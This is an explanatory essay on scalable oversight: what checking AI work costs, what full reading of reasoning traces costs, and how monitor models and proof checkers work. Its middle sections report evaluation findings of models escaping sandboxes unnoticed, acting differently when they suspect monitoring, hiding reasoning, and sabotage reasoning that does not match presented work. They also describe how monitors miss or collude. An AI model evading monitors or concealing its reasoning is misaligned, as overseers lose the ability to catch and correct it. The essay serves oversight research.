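# Explanations that could be checked in principle but cost too much to check

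## What it means for an explanation to be too costly to check

Scalable oversight is the area of AI safety research on supervising AI systems that produce work their overseers can't check in practice. Sometimes the work is too difficult for a person to judge, but often it is just too long. A person could check any part of it, and could check all of it given enough time, but nobody has the time. An explanation of what an AI system did can likewise be correct and available to anyone, but go unread because it is too long.

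*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) considers a language model that drafts long legal documents. A lawyer can judge any clause of a draft, and every clause matters, since misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. To train the model, its developers need a label for each draft, which is a judgment of the draft's quality that the training process uses to adjust the model. Having an expert read a draft carefully is far too expensive for a single label. If each reading takes eight hours and training requires 10,000 drafts, the labels would take 80,000 hours, or about forty years of full-time work for one lawyer.

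An explanation is too costly to check when a check exists but exceeds the *budget*, meaning the reviewer hours, money or computation available for checking. For some questions, no check exists. For example, nobody can establish on the day of signing that a contract will still suit both parties in twenty years. For many others, the check fits within the budget and someone just has to do it. Whether an explanation is too costly to check depends on the purpose and the budget as well as the explanation itself. Eight hours of a lawyer's time is far too much for a training label but trivial for a company about to sign that contract in a fifty-million-dollar deal. A larger budget or a less demanding method can bring a check within reach, but a larger budget doesn't help when no check exists.

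### The vocabulary of checking

Most of the terms come from the theory of interactive proofs, a branch of computer science about what a weak party can safely learn from a powerful one it does not trust. The *verifier* is the person, program or weaker AI that checks a claim with limited time or computing power, in the example the lawyer. The *prover* is the more powerful, untrusted party that makes the claim and supplies evidence for it, here the language model. A *certificate* is a written object that lets the verifier confirm a claim without redoing the work that found it. For example, a finished sudoku grid lets the verifier confirm that the puzzle has a solution.

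A *specification* is the exact statement of what the prover has to show. For example, "these two numbers multiply to give that one" is a specification nobody will argue about. The claim "this contract protects the tenant" is still too vague to be a specification. Somebody has to make it precise, and then confirm that the precise version is the one that matters.

*Soundness* is the guarantee that the verifier rejects a false claim, except with a small stated probability. Multiplying two proposed factors of a number is a sound check, because a wrong pair never produces that number. *Completeness* is the guarantee that a true claim can pass. A lawyer who approves only clauses copied from a standard form may never approve a bad one, but the procedure is incomplete because it rejects good clauses that are new. A check needs both properties, because a verifier that rejects every claim is sound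 but never accepts a true one.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues quantify the two guarantees when two AI provers argue opposite sides before a verifier. Their protocol has completeness $c$ if, for a true claim, the honest prover gets the verifier to accept with probability at least $c$, whatever the opponent does. It has soundness $s$ if the verifier accepts a false claim with probability at most $s$, even when the dishonest prover has unlimited computing time. They require $c > 1/2 > s$. Given a fixed gap between $c$ and $s$, repeating the protocol enough times and taking the majority verdict makes both kinds of error as rare as desired.

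The last two terms, *robust* and *brittle*, describe the argument itself. A robust argument keeps its conclusion when a small share of its steps are wrong. For example, an average over ten thousand ratings barely moves if fifty of them are mistaken. A brittle argument fails if a single step is wrong, as a long algebraic derivation does. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, explain why this affects the amount of checking needed. A verifier can spot-check if the result survives a few wrong answers, but has to check every answer if the result depends on all of them. They consider robustness a natural requirement, since human judgements contain errors anyway and a result that one error can overturn does not mean much. But they also open with the contract example, where the verdict "every clause is acceptable" is very brittle, because one unacceptable clause makes it false.

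### Why checking is often cheaper than finding

Oversight with limited resources has a chance because checking an answer often takes much less work than producing it. A person solving a sudoku may try and discard many candidates, but anyone can check the finished grid by confirming that each of its 27 rows, columns and boxes contains the digits one to nine. The difference is even larger for factoring. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two factors of a 270-digit number, which Weis found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. The search took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, the work of one graphics processor running for 30 years, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026). A laptop can check the result in a tiny fraction of a second by multiplying the two 135-digit factors.

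In computer science, NP is the class of problems in which every "yes" answer has a certificate that a computer can check quickly. Most researchers believe that some of these problems are harder to solve than to check, but this question, known as P versus NP, is still open.

Wentworth (2022), in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, argues that NP problems don't show that checking is generally easier than generating, because NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. His counterexample is that writing a program that eventually halts is trivial, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts.

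In the replies to the post, Wentworth and a commenter debated how much this matters. The commenter argued that a verifier can refuse anything unclear. If a contractor delivers a program that does not obviously halt, the client can send it back and ask for one that does. In the terms above, this makes the prover supply the certificate. The commenter added that reviewing a paper ordinarily takes less effort than writing it, and that investigators catch fraud with a fraction of the effort that went into it. Wentworth replied that these checks look easy because nobody expects them to catch everything, and that a prover who wants to deceive will search for exactly the cases that get past the verifier. The commenter answered that delegation needs only a meaningful chance of catching a cheat, and that a security hole, however hard to find, is usually easy to recognise once someone points to it.

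A reviewer can prove that an explanation has a flaw by showing the flaw, but there is no obvious way to prove that it has none. An AI that keeps pointing out real problems is useful, but after those problems are fixed, the overseer still doesn't know whether others remain. Most of what people want from oversight is the harder kind of claim, that there are no flaws left.

Everyday tasks vary widely in how hard it is to check an answer compared with producing one. Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, notes that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, that fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and that anyone can propose a diet in a sentence while testing it takes years. He adds that preparation can make checking easier. An answer key lets someone mark a competition problem in seconds, and a good set of tests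 shows whether a program works without anyone having to read it line by line. Someone has to do the work of making the key or the tests beforehand, but that work is spread over every answer they are later used to check.

### Oversight as a budget per action

In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (2024), the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris focuses on a mundane case in which AIs take a great many actions, and people could eventually understand any one of them, but doing so would take prohibitively long. A good oversight technique then lets people make better judgements in the same time, or equally good ones in less. Shlegeris thinks this case is more important than the one people often have in mind when they discuss scalable oversight, in which a very powerful AI does something no human could ever understand.

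On this view, an AI project has to set an oversight budget for each action, which determines how subtle a problem its reviewers can catch. For example, a team with 1,000 reviewer hours a week and a million actions to oversee in that time has 3.6 seconds for each. It can spend an hour on one action, but that leaves about a thousand others unreviewed.

The discussion under the post gives an example of such an action, in which an AI fixes a bug and submits the change to a shared code base. The reviewer must rate the change and decide whether it introduces a vulnerability. This requires understanding the relevant code, the tests the AI added and the purpose of the fix, but not knowing what the best fix would have been.

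Shlegeris expects much of the risk from AI to come from early models that are not much smarter than people, and his argument depends on this forecast. An investigation that used the whole project's budget would probably catch a dangerous action by such a model, but the action could easily get past the few minutes of review it would actually receive. He grants that for arbitrarily subtle actions, "we can't afford to oversee it" and "we could never oversee it" are equivalent, and more actions will be like that as models pull further ahead of their reviewers.

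Developers partly choose the budget. If larger models learn more from each label, developers might do best to buy far fewer labels and pay far more for each, which could make something like the eight-hour contract reading affordable again. Shlegeris treats this trade-off as an open question and calls for research on it. He also distinguishes throughput from latency. Reviewers may keep up with the total volume but still deliver each verdict too late, so that an AI agent sits idle waiting for approval or training uses out-of-date labels.

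### Human checking as the scarce input

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply a similar idea to a whole economy. They arrange all tasks on a line from 0 to 1, from easiest to hardest to automate, and give each task two costs:

$$c_A(i) = \frac{i}{K}, \qquad c_H(i) = \frac{w \, t(i)}{S}$$

The first formula gives the cost of having an AI do task $i$, which falls as effective computing power, $K$, grows. The second gives the cost of having a person verify the result, and it does not include $K$. Here $w$ is the wage, $t(i)$ is the time before a mistake would come to light, and $S$ is the verifier's accumulated experience. A compiler reveals a programming error in milliseconds, while a bad venture investment may take years to show, and whoever vouched for it stays responsible throughout.

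Firms automate a task when $c_A$ is below the wage, and can afford to check it when $c_H$ is below a verification budget $B$. The worrying tasks are cheap to automate but too expensive to check. The most extreme cases, according to Catalini and colleagues, are tasks whose errors surface so late that no budget would be enough to check them, which is the "no check exists" case again. Firms still have a reason to deploy AI on tasks they can't afford to check. In *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, Murray describes AI tools producing more code than anyone can realistically audit, and companies often shipping it anyway.

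Suppose it is practical for people to check only the 40 percent of tasks that are easiest to automate. If AI does only the easiest 30 percent, people can check all of its work. If it does the easiest 80 percent, they can check half, and if it does every task, they can check 40 percent. In this example, more computing power lets AI do more tasks, but people can still check only the same ones, so the share of AI's work that they can check falls.

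The fall depends not only on the two cost formulas but also on the hard-to-automate tasks in the example being the hard-to-check ones. Had the checkable tasks been scattered evenly along the line, the share would have stayed at 40 percent throughout. The share could also fall for two other reasons. The first is volume. Expert hours are finite, so if the number of outputs doubles and each check takes as long as before, the checked share halves. The second is a loss of expertise. Catalini and colleagues assume that people build experience by doing the work, so automating junior jobs removes the work that would have trained future verifiers. They cite a 16 percent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. That is consistent with their account, but it measures jobs and is little evidence yet about anyone's ability to check. The volume argument looks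 the strongest of the three, since it requires only that expert hours are limited and that checking does not improve quickly.

The core model also takes wages, budgets and the growth of computing power as given. It treats verification as human work almost by definition, because once a machine can perform a check, such as running a test, that check counts as execution. The human bottleneck is therefore partly a result of how the model defines verification. How much checking will in fact resist automation is an empirical question that the model cannot settle.

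Catalini and colleagues list developments that would weaken their conclusion. Better monitoring tools would reveal errors sooner and lower $t$. Simulated practice could rebuild experience. Legal liability would make firms pay for failures and so raise what they are willing to spend on checking. In some fields, such as mathematical proof, checking is inherently cheap, and nobody needs to understand how the AI found its answer. Catalini and colleagues expect that using AI monitors to do the reading, though far cheaper, would create false confidence, because a checker that resembles the system it checks will tend to miss the same errors. Their model represents this with a penalty factor far above one, which they assume rather than measure. The factor should be smaller for a checker that tends to miss different errors.

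Even when there is a budget for checking, people may not use it. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who chooses whether to hand a task to an AI and how hard to check the result. Each extra unit of checking takes more effort than the last and catches fewer additional errors. In their illustrative setting, the AI succeeds 65 percent of the time and the worker 75 percent. A worker who is poor at spotting AI errors, and for whom the task takes 2 units of effort, gets a payoff of 2.5 from doing it and 3.1 from handing it over unchecked, while the employer's payoff drops from 6.9 to 4.9. The worker is acting rationally, because they do not bear the employer's losses. In the model, a slight difference in checking ability can also shift a worker abruptly from careful review to none.

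Anyone deciding whether people can oversee a model's reasoning should therefore first estimate the resources a full check would take. If it would take more than they have, they can try a less demanding method: machine checking, a shorter explanation, a random sample, an interactive proof or a debate. They should then measure which errors the human checkers catch, and claim no more than the check supports.

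## Working out what a full reading of a model's reasoning would cost

Most of the strongest AI models write text for themselves before they answer, called a *reasoning trace* or chain of thought. In it, a model tries out approaches, corrects itself and plans what to do next, usually in ordinary language. Researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that this gives overseers a unique opportunity to check the text for an intent to misbehave. They also warned that this method misses some misbehaviour and that the opportunity may be fragile.

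The cost of reading a model's reasoning depends on which traces are to be read, what the reader should look for, who the reader is and how long each trace takes to read. An overseer who says only that people can read the reasoning hasn't yet said what that would cost.

### Putting a price on the reading

Overseers only partly control which traces they can read. A developer can read the raw text its own models write, but customers and regulators often can't. *Beyond Training* (2026), which tabulates what vendors' documentation offered in May 2026, records that OpenAI gave its customers summaries of the reasoning and withheld the text itself. Anthropic could return either the full text or a summary written by a model, but some of its strongest models returned neither unless the customer asked. A summary is quicker to read, but its reader has to trust that whatever wrote it kept the important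 parts. An *agent*, a model that acts by running code or using other tools, also leaves a record of its actions and their results. The trace and this record together make up the transcript, which can be much longer than the trace alone.

How much work a full reading takes depends just as much on what counts as a flaw. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before release, says in its *Technical primer* (2026) that monitoring can detect mistakes, attempts at unauthorised actions and the pursuit of an unapproved strategy. An attempt to open a forbidden file may take up one line, which a simple text search would find. Finding a mistake in a calculation requires redoing the calculation. An unapproved strategy may be spread over the whole trace in steps that each look harmless, so the reader has to keep all of it in mind. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can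 Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) draws a related distinction between asking which steps a model took, such as whether it applied a certain theorem, and asking why it gave its answer. The second question is harder to settle from any single passage.

The reader also has to be able to recognise the flaw. A fluent reader with no training in cryptography can read a whole trace about encryption code without checking any of it.

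With these choices made, the rest is arithmetic. If a model produces $N$ traces a day, each $L$ words long, and a person reads $v$ words a minute, the reading takes

$$H = \frac{N \times L}{60\,v}$$

hours a day. Take an invented case with 10,000 traces a day, 20,000 words in each, and readers who manage 250 words a minute. Each trace takes 80 minutes, and a day's traces take about 13,300 hours. That is a full day's work for some 1,670 people who read for eight hours without a break. At an assumed $50 an hour, it costs about $670,000 a day. The team in the previous section that had 3.6 seconds for each action would get through 15 words.

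Even this estimate is low, because 250 words a minute is a pace for following ordinary prose and leaves no time for checking it. If the reader stops for five minutes every 500 words to verify something, a trace takes 280 minutes instead of 80, and the staff grows to about 5,800. The number of flaws those readers would notice has to be measured separately.

AISI's December 2026 tests of recent models included reasoning text tens of thousands of words long, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The invented trace of 20,000 words is therefore at the low end of what models write on long tasks, though far above what they write for an everyday question. Overseers can substitute their own figure. OpenAI reports how many *tokens* (word fragments, roughly three-quarters of an English word each) a model used for reasoning, even where it hides the reasoning, so a customer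 can estimate the cost of reading text they aren't allowed to see.

The number of traces is probably too low. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had searched about 481 million transcripts for cases in which its models had reached the open internet during security tests (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*). If people had spent one minute on each transcript, the search would have taken eight million hours, or about 4,000 working years.

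### Giving the reading to another model

Developers therefore use a *monitor*, a language model that reads another model's reasoning, its actions or both, and passes a few of them to people. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement as now common. The aim is to block an action before it does harm.

The automated monitor's share of the work is cheap. In the invented example, 20,000 words come to about 27,000 tokens, so the monitor processes 270 million tokens a day. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, that costs about $1,350 a day, or 0.2 percent of the bill for human readers. A monitor that has to approve each action before it happens costs more because it must reprocess the growing transcript each time, but even at twenty times the price it would cost far less than human readers.

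Most of the remaining cost comes from the monitor's mistakes. It can miss a violation or raise a false alarm about a sound trace. Suppose that 10 of the day's 10,000 traces contain a real violation, and that the monitor misses 19 percent of violations and wrongly flags 1 percent of sound traces. It then catches about 8 of the 10 and adds about 100 false alarms. Reading these 108 traces takes 144 hours, or a day's work for 18 readers. That is far fewer than 1,670 readers, but they spend nearly all of their time on false alarms. If the monitor's false-alarm rate were a tenth as high, three readers would be enough.

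Missed violations add nothing to the cost of monitoring. If the monitor in the example missed 51 percent of violations instead of 19, people would still have about 105 traces to read, so the overseer would pay almost the same for much worse monitoring. To learn the miss rate, the overseer has to plant known violations and count how many the monitor flags, or have people read a random sample of the traces it let through.

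Both miss rates in the example are measurements from AISI's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), as reported in ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post. GPT-6.2 Astra, one of OpenAI's strongest models, missed 19 percent of known violations when it monitored another model, and 51 percent when it was also given that model's written reasoning.

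More evidence made the monitor worse, whereas *Monitoring Monitorability* had earlier found that monitors with access to the reasoning outperformed monitors that saw only actions, and that longer traces were typically easier to monitor. One possible explanation is that a plausible written reason stops the monitor from flagging an action it would otherwise have caught. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reported on research that suggests this. Whatever the cause, an overseer can't assume that a monitor gets better when it has more to read, and has to measure the effect for each combination of monitor and model.

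People may also be unable to keep up with what the monitor flags. According to the same account of AISI's letter, about 30,000 agents work at once on Anthropic's internal platform, and an automated system had flagged about 100,000 transcripts. People looked at around 50 of those. If the 50 had been picked at random, a real violation among the flagged transcripts would have had a 0.05 percent chance of reaching a person. Ranking the alarms well by seriousness would raise that chance a great deal, but whether a person saw the violation would then depend on the ranking, which a machine also produces.

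Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts turned up four incidents, including one from January 2026 that the company did not discover until August. According to Stan, the four models had gained access because someone had misconfigured the test environment, which was supposed to have no internet connection. The case supports keeping transcripts, since a machine can search them again with little effort once somebody knows what to look for. It also shows that a serious event can go unnoticed in them for seven months.

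### When the monitor and the model make the same mistakes

How much a second monitor helps depends on how often it misses the same violations as the first. If each monitor misses 19 percent of violations, and their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same violation only 3.6 percent of the time ($0.19 \times 0.19$). If they miss the same violations, the figure stays at 19 percent. Real pairs presumably fall somewhere between, and the overseer can find out where by comparing which planted violations each one misses.

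A monitor can share the mistakes of the model it watches, because developers often build both from similar data with similar methods, and sometimes use copies of one model for both. If the model misunderstands how a piece of software works and bases an argument on that misunderstanding, a monitor with the same false belief will find the argument correct. A person who knew the software would see the error at once. Catalini and colleagues account for shared mistakes with an assumed penalty, but the real effect will vary between pairs of models and monitors. It should also depend on the type of flaw. A monitor can notice that the model deleted a file without permission even if it knows no more than the model does, but it may need to know more to notice a subtle mathematical mistake.

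More troublingly, the monitor might detect the flaw and not report it. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists collusion between monitor and model among the ways monitoring can fail, along with the simpler problem of a monitor that is too weak. Using a monitor from a different developer should reduce the overlap in honest mistakes. It may also help against collusion, but that is harder to test because a monitor that colludes in real use might still flag every flaw in a test.

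### Whether the reasoning is in the trace at all

The cost estimate so far rests on the assumption that someone who read the whole trace carefully would know how the model reached its answer. That holds only if the model wrote its reasoning down. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* treats monitoring as a sequence of five conditions, the last of which is that the monitor catches the harm, and recommends looking for the first condition that fails. If a trace is too long, the failure is in the reading, and more readers or a cheaper monitor can fix it. Spending more on reading won't help if the trace leaves out the reasoning that mattered, because that failure happens before anyone reads it.

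A model's written reasoning can omit steps that the model didn't need to write down. A language model passes its input through many layers of computation to produce each word, and it can work through several steps of a problem in those layers before writing anything, much as a person adds two small numbers without paper. It has to write steps down once a problem needs more of them than the layers can perform.

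AISI measured that limit in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) by having models answer mathematics problems without writing any working. Its researchers rated each problem's difficulty by estimating how long a strong competition student would need to solve it, not by how long the model took. 凤凰网科技 reports that GPT-6 Astra solved problems at the 40-minute level, while the best model tested before it had reached only about 6 minutes.

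*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used a broader set of tasks and reached a similar result. It estimated that the model succeeds half the time, without writing out its reasoning, on tasks between 8 minutes and an hour long, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The range is wide because the model solved nearly every task, which left few hard enough to locate its limit. The same researchers' earlier median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade, but GPT-6 Astra probably did both in 2026.

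If a task falls within the 40-minute limit, a model may be able to do it without writing anything, so an overseer can't tell from the text of a trace whether it is complete, partial or irrelevant. On a much longer task, the model has to write down at least some of its reasoning, but it could still make any one of the task's many short decisions without writing about it. The 40-minute figure comes from mathematics, and the limit may be different for deciding whether to follow an instruction.

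### Why written reasoning is becoming less complete

Developers will find the causes of this change hard to avoid. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang and colleagues studied four parts of a model's development: initial training on large amounts of text, architecture, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text that other models wrote. They examined how these affect two measurable abilities, which are solving problems without written reasoning and *controllability*, the ability to follow instructions about what the written reasoning contains.

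Models with better initial training, as measured by lower *perplexity*, could do more reasoning without writing it down. Perplexity describes how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Some changes of architecture also increased how much reasoning models could do without writing. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected further evidence for the link between perplexity and unwritten reasoning and called on all the leading developers to publish the relationship for their own models. Initial training directly aims to lower perplexity, so a developer can't easily give up that improvement to keep traces informative. The post also mentions a report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a design that runs its data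 through the same layers repeatedly and so does more computation for each word it writes.

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their own reasoning traces, and became worse at it with more training after the initial stage and with more time to think. This was reassuring because a model that can't choose what it writes can't easily hide things from a reader. But by November, Wang and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning and model-written training data can increase this control. They call both abilities imperfect stand-ins for what overseers care about, which is whether a monitor would catch the model misbehaving, but still conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more capable.

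AISI tested whether models can control their reasoning by telling them to leave specified content out of it. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still had difficulty keeping it up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gives no figure for how often models leave things out without being told to. The difficulty at great length helps overseers somewhat, because the longest traces, which are the least practical for people to read, are also the ones in which a model has the least control over what it reveals.

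### What the monitor can still see

If the trace is incomplete, a monitor can still watch the model's actions. AISI tested how well this works by having models try to leave a simulated *sandbox*, an environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. The figure was 32 percent for the newest model in the test, which AISI identifies only by the code name DERWENT.

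The 45 percent figure covers only the runs in which the model made an attempt. Claude Mythos 5.2 refused in 64 percent of its runs, so unnoticed escapes made up about 16 percent of all runs. The model was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. Even so, the comparison with earlier models shows a decline, and it shows that watching actions alone does not make up for a trace that has become less informative.

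Models also behave differently when they suspect that someone is watching. Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in a test in 96 percent of the runs of one evaluation, and OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew about a monitor. The cost of reading is therefore a misleading guide to how much a model reasons. If the average trace in the invented example shrank from 20,000 words to 5,000, the number of readers needed would fall from 1,670 to about 420, but the model might be reasoning as much as before and writing less of it down. Awareness of testing also makes any miss rate measured with planted violations less reliable, since the model may write differently when the violations are its own and it believes no one is checking.

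Reading the trace is still worth the effort. In another set of tests, AISI looked at cases in which a model had a history of reasoning about sabotage and continued with it. In 65 percent of these cases, Claude Mythos Preview's private reasoning did not match the work it presented, compared with 5 to 8 percent for two earlier Claude models. AISI designed the check to find models that reason about sabotage but present their work as harmless, and an overseer who saw only the finished work could not have noticed the mismatch. OpenAI reported a marked decline in how well monitors can follow GPT-6 Astra's reasoning, but it also found that the reasoning stayed transparent when its agents tried to tamper with records of their own activity.

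AISI sees no sign that the decline will reverse on its own, but it concludes that monitoring remains useful, especially when the misbehaviour is hard to conceal or takes long reasoning to carry out. Before paying for any reading, an overseer can therefore check whether the tasks need written reasoning by giving the model a sample of them with that reasoning turned off, which costs little. If the model fails, the trace probably contains some of the work, and reading it may be worth the 80 minutes. However, *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* argues that monitoring can fail even when a model needs to write in order to succeed. If the model succeeds without writing, the money is better spent on checking its actions or the finished answer, or on methods that examine its internal activity.

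## Having a machine check a proof too long to read

When a model's answer is a mathematical proof, an overseer can leave all the line-by-line checking to a computer. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge published about 17 million lines of computer-checkable code and no paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). At two minutes a page, one person would need about four working years to read them. Mathematicians certified the proof as correct the next day, although nobody had read it through.

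### How a proof checker works

A *proof checker* is a program that checks that each step of a proof follows from stated rules of logic. Ordinary proofs skip steps that a trained reader can fill in, so someone first has to rewrite the proof in a formal language that leaves nothing out. Most mathematicians who do this use Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that their shared library, Mathlib, holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions.

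A small program inside Lean, called the *kernel*, checks the proofs. It takes the theorems in order and reads the statement and proof of each. A proof records which rule or earlier theorem to apply to what. Suppose a proof applies an earlier theorem, that the square of any even number is even, to the fact that 6 is even. The kernel checks that it has already accepted both the theorem and the fact, that the fact has exactly the form the theorem requires, and that the result is the statement being proved, "the square of 6 is even". If any check fails, the kernel rejects the proof. Otherwise, it adds the new theorem to those that later proofs may use.

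The kernel needs no information about who wrote the proof or how they found it. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, describe the design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. The AI is the prover, the kernel is the verifier, and the formal proof is the certificate. A longer proof takes more machine time, but it doesn't require more human trust, because the same code checks every step. (Some proof formats even let a verifier read only a few places.)

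For decades, writing the formal proof was the hardest part. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 work-years and was about 500,000 lines long. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days. Hales gives both figures. Formal proofs are now quick to produce and far too long to read, which is the situation proof checkers suit best.

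### Some true statements have only long proofs

Machine time is also limited, and proving a true statement can take more of it than is available. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that this happens even with the obvious statement that eleven pigeons can't each have a hole to themselves if there are only ten holes. To express this for a simple logic program, one introduces a yes-or-no variable for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole, 110 in all. Eleven conditions require every pigeon to have a hole, and 550 more forbid any two pigeons from sharing one. The program has to derive a contradiction from these 561 conditions.

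Haken studied resolution, a proof system whose only rule is to conclude "B or C" from "A or B" and "not A, or C". He showed that the number of steps in even the shortest resolution proof for the pigeonhole problem grows exponentially with the number of holes. But a system with rules for counting needs only a few lines, however many pigeons there are, so the length of the shortest proof depends on the rules as well as on the statement.

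Kurt Gödel had found a more extreme version, his speed-up theorem, in 1936. Suppose S is a consistent system that can handle arithmetic, and take the sentence "this sentence has no proof in S with fewer than $10^{100}$ symbols". If S had a proof that short, the sentence would be false, and S could confirm that by checking the proof, so S would contradict itself. The sentence is therefore true. S can prove it, but only by something like ruling out every shorter string of symbols one by one. A stronger system that includes the assumption "S is consistent" can prove it in a few pages, by the argument just given. Gödel's theorem is that moving to a stronger system can shorten some proofs by more than any computable function of their new length.

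A checker with fixed rules and a fixed budget will therefore never confirm some true claims, even if it never accepts a false one, because their proofs are too long. Adding stronger rules makes some of those proofs short enough to check, but the overseer then has to trust the new rules. No general formula gives the length of proof a statement will need. If one did, a computer could find out whether any statement has a proof by trying every proof up to that length, and no program can do this for every statement.

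An example from 2016 shows how large a useful certificate can get. Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek asked whether one can colour the whole numbers from 1 to $n$ red and blue so that no three numbers with $a^2 + b^2 = c^2$, such as 3, 4 and 5, all have the same colour. This problem, called the *Boolean Pythagorean triples* problem, has a solution for every $n$ up to 7,824 and none from 7,825 on. The certificate for 7,824 is a list of colours, which a laptop can check at once. Showing that no colouring works for 7,825 meant ruling out about $10^{2355}$ candidates. Their program did this in about two days on 800 processor cores and wrote a proof of almost 200 terabytes, which a checking program confirmed. The gap between the two certificates illustrates the difficulty described earlier, that showing a flaw is much easier than showing there is none.

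### Checking the Riemann proof

Alpöge's proof is much smaller than that one. It has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, or modules, according to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap*. Lean can export a proof as raw data for other programs to check, and the export of this proof is 61.6 gigabytes. Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran the checks on the day of the release and logged the results in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A checker called con-leche accepted the full export in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 processor threads. Another, nanoda, took 27 minutes 42 seconds on 80 threads.

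Con-leche used about 3.5 thread-hours of processor time in total, and nanoda used about 37. If a thread costs five cents an hour to rent, the two checks cost about 17 cents and $1.85. A person who spent ten seconds on each line would need 48,000 hours, or 24 working years.

These runs show that the code proves something. To certify that it proves the Riemann hypothesis, the Lean and Mathlib communities applied four criteria that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out eight days earlier in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The formal statement must match the intended one, the code must compile, it must prove that exact statement, and the proof must not depend on a bug in the checker. The communities' joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), explains how the proof met each criterion.

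Only the match between the formal statement and the intended one needed human readers. Mathlib already contained a definition of the Riemann hypothesis, two lines long, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. It concerns the zeta function $\zeta$, which takes complex numbers as inputs, and amounts to

$$\zeta(s) = 0,\quad s \notin \{-2, -4, -6, \dots\},\quad s \neq 1 \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

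In words, every zero has real part one half, apart from the well-understood zeros at the negative even numbers. The condition $s \neq 1$ is needed because Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere, while mathematicians leave $\zeta$ undefined at 1. A reader has to notice details like this and decide that they are harmless, and also has to trust Mathlib's definition of $\zeta$ and everything it depends on. Writing those definitions took far more work than reading two lines, but Mathlib's contributors had done it beforehand, much as the writer of an answer key does.

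Compiling the code means having Lean process all of it without errors. Dozens of people did this and got the same export. It takes a large computer. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic lent him one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes.

The third criterion guards against a project defining something trivial, giving it a familiar name and proving that instead. To rule this out, the community wrote a separate file that contained only Mathlib's statement, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was identical to it. Sutherland's log also shows that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, so nobody had added the conclusion as an assumption.

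For the last criterion, the export was run through several checkers, some of them written by third parties in other programming languages. A few of these runs at first produced no verdict. An older version of con-leche declined the proof because it could not handle one construction in it, which a newer version fixed. Lean4lean reached its step limit on five modules, which passed once Sutherland raised the limit. In both cases the original check was sound but incomplete.

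On 25 November, Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a version of the proof about 230 times shorter. It has 76,000 lines in 794 modules and proves exactly the same statements. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) records that all six of the kernels that now come with Lean accepted it in a five-hour run. At ten seconds a line, a person could read it in about five working weeks. The theorem therefore didn't require the original 17 million lines, which resulted from how Alpöge and Claude had written the proof. The shorter version was also no less trustworthy, because the kernels would have rejected it if Sernau's team had introduced an error, and a reader who had confirmed the statement for the long version didn't have to check it again.

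### Bugs in the checker

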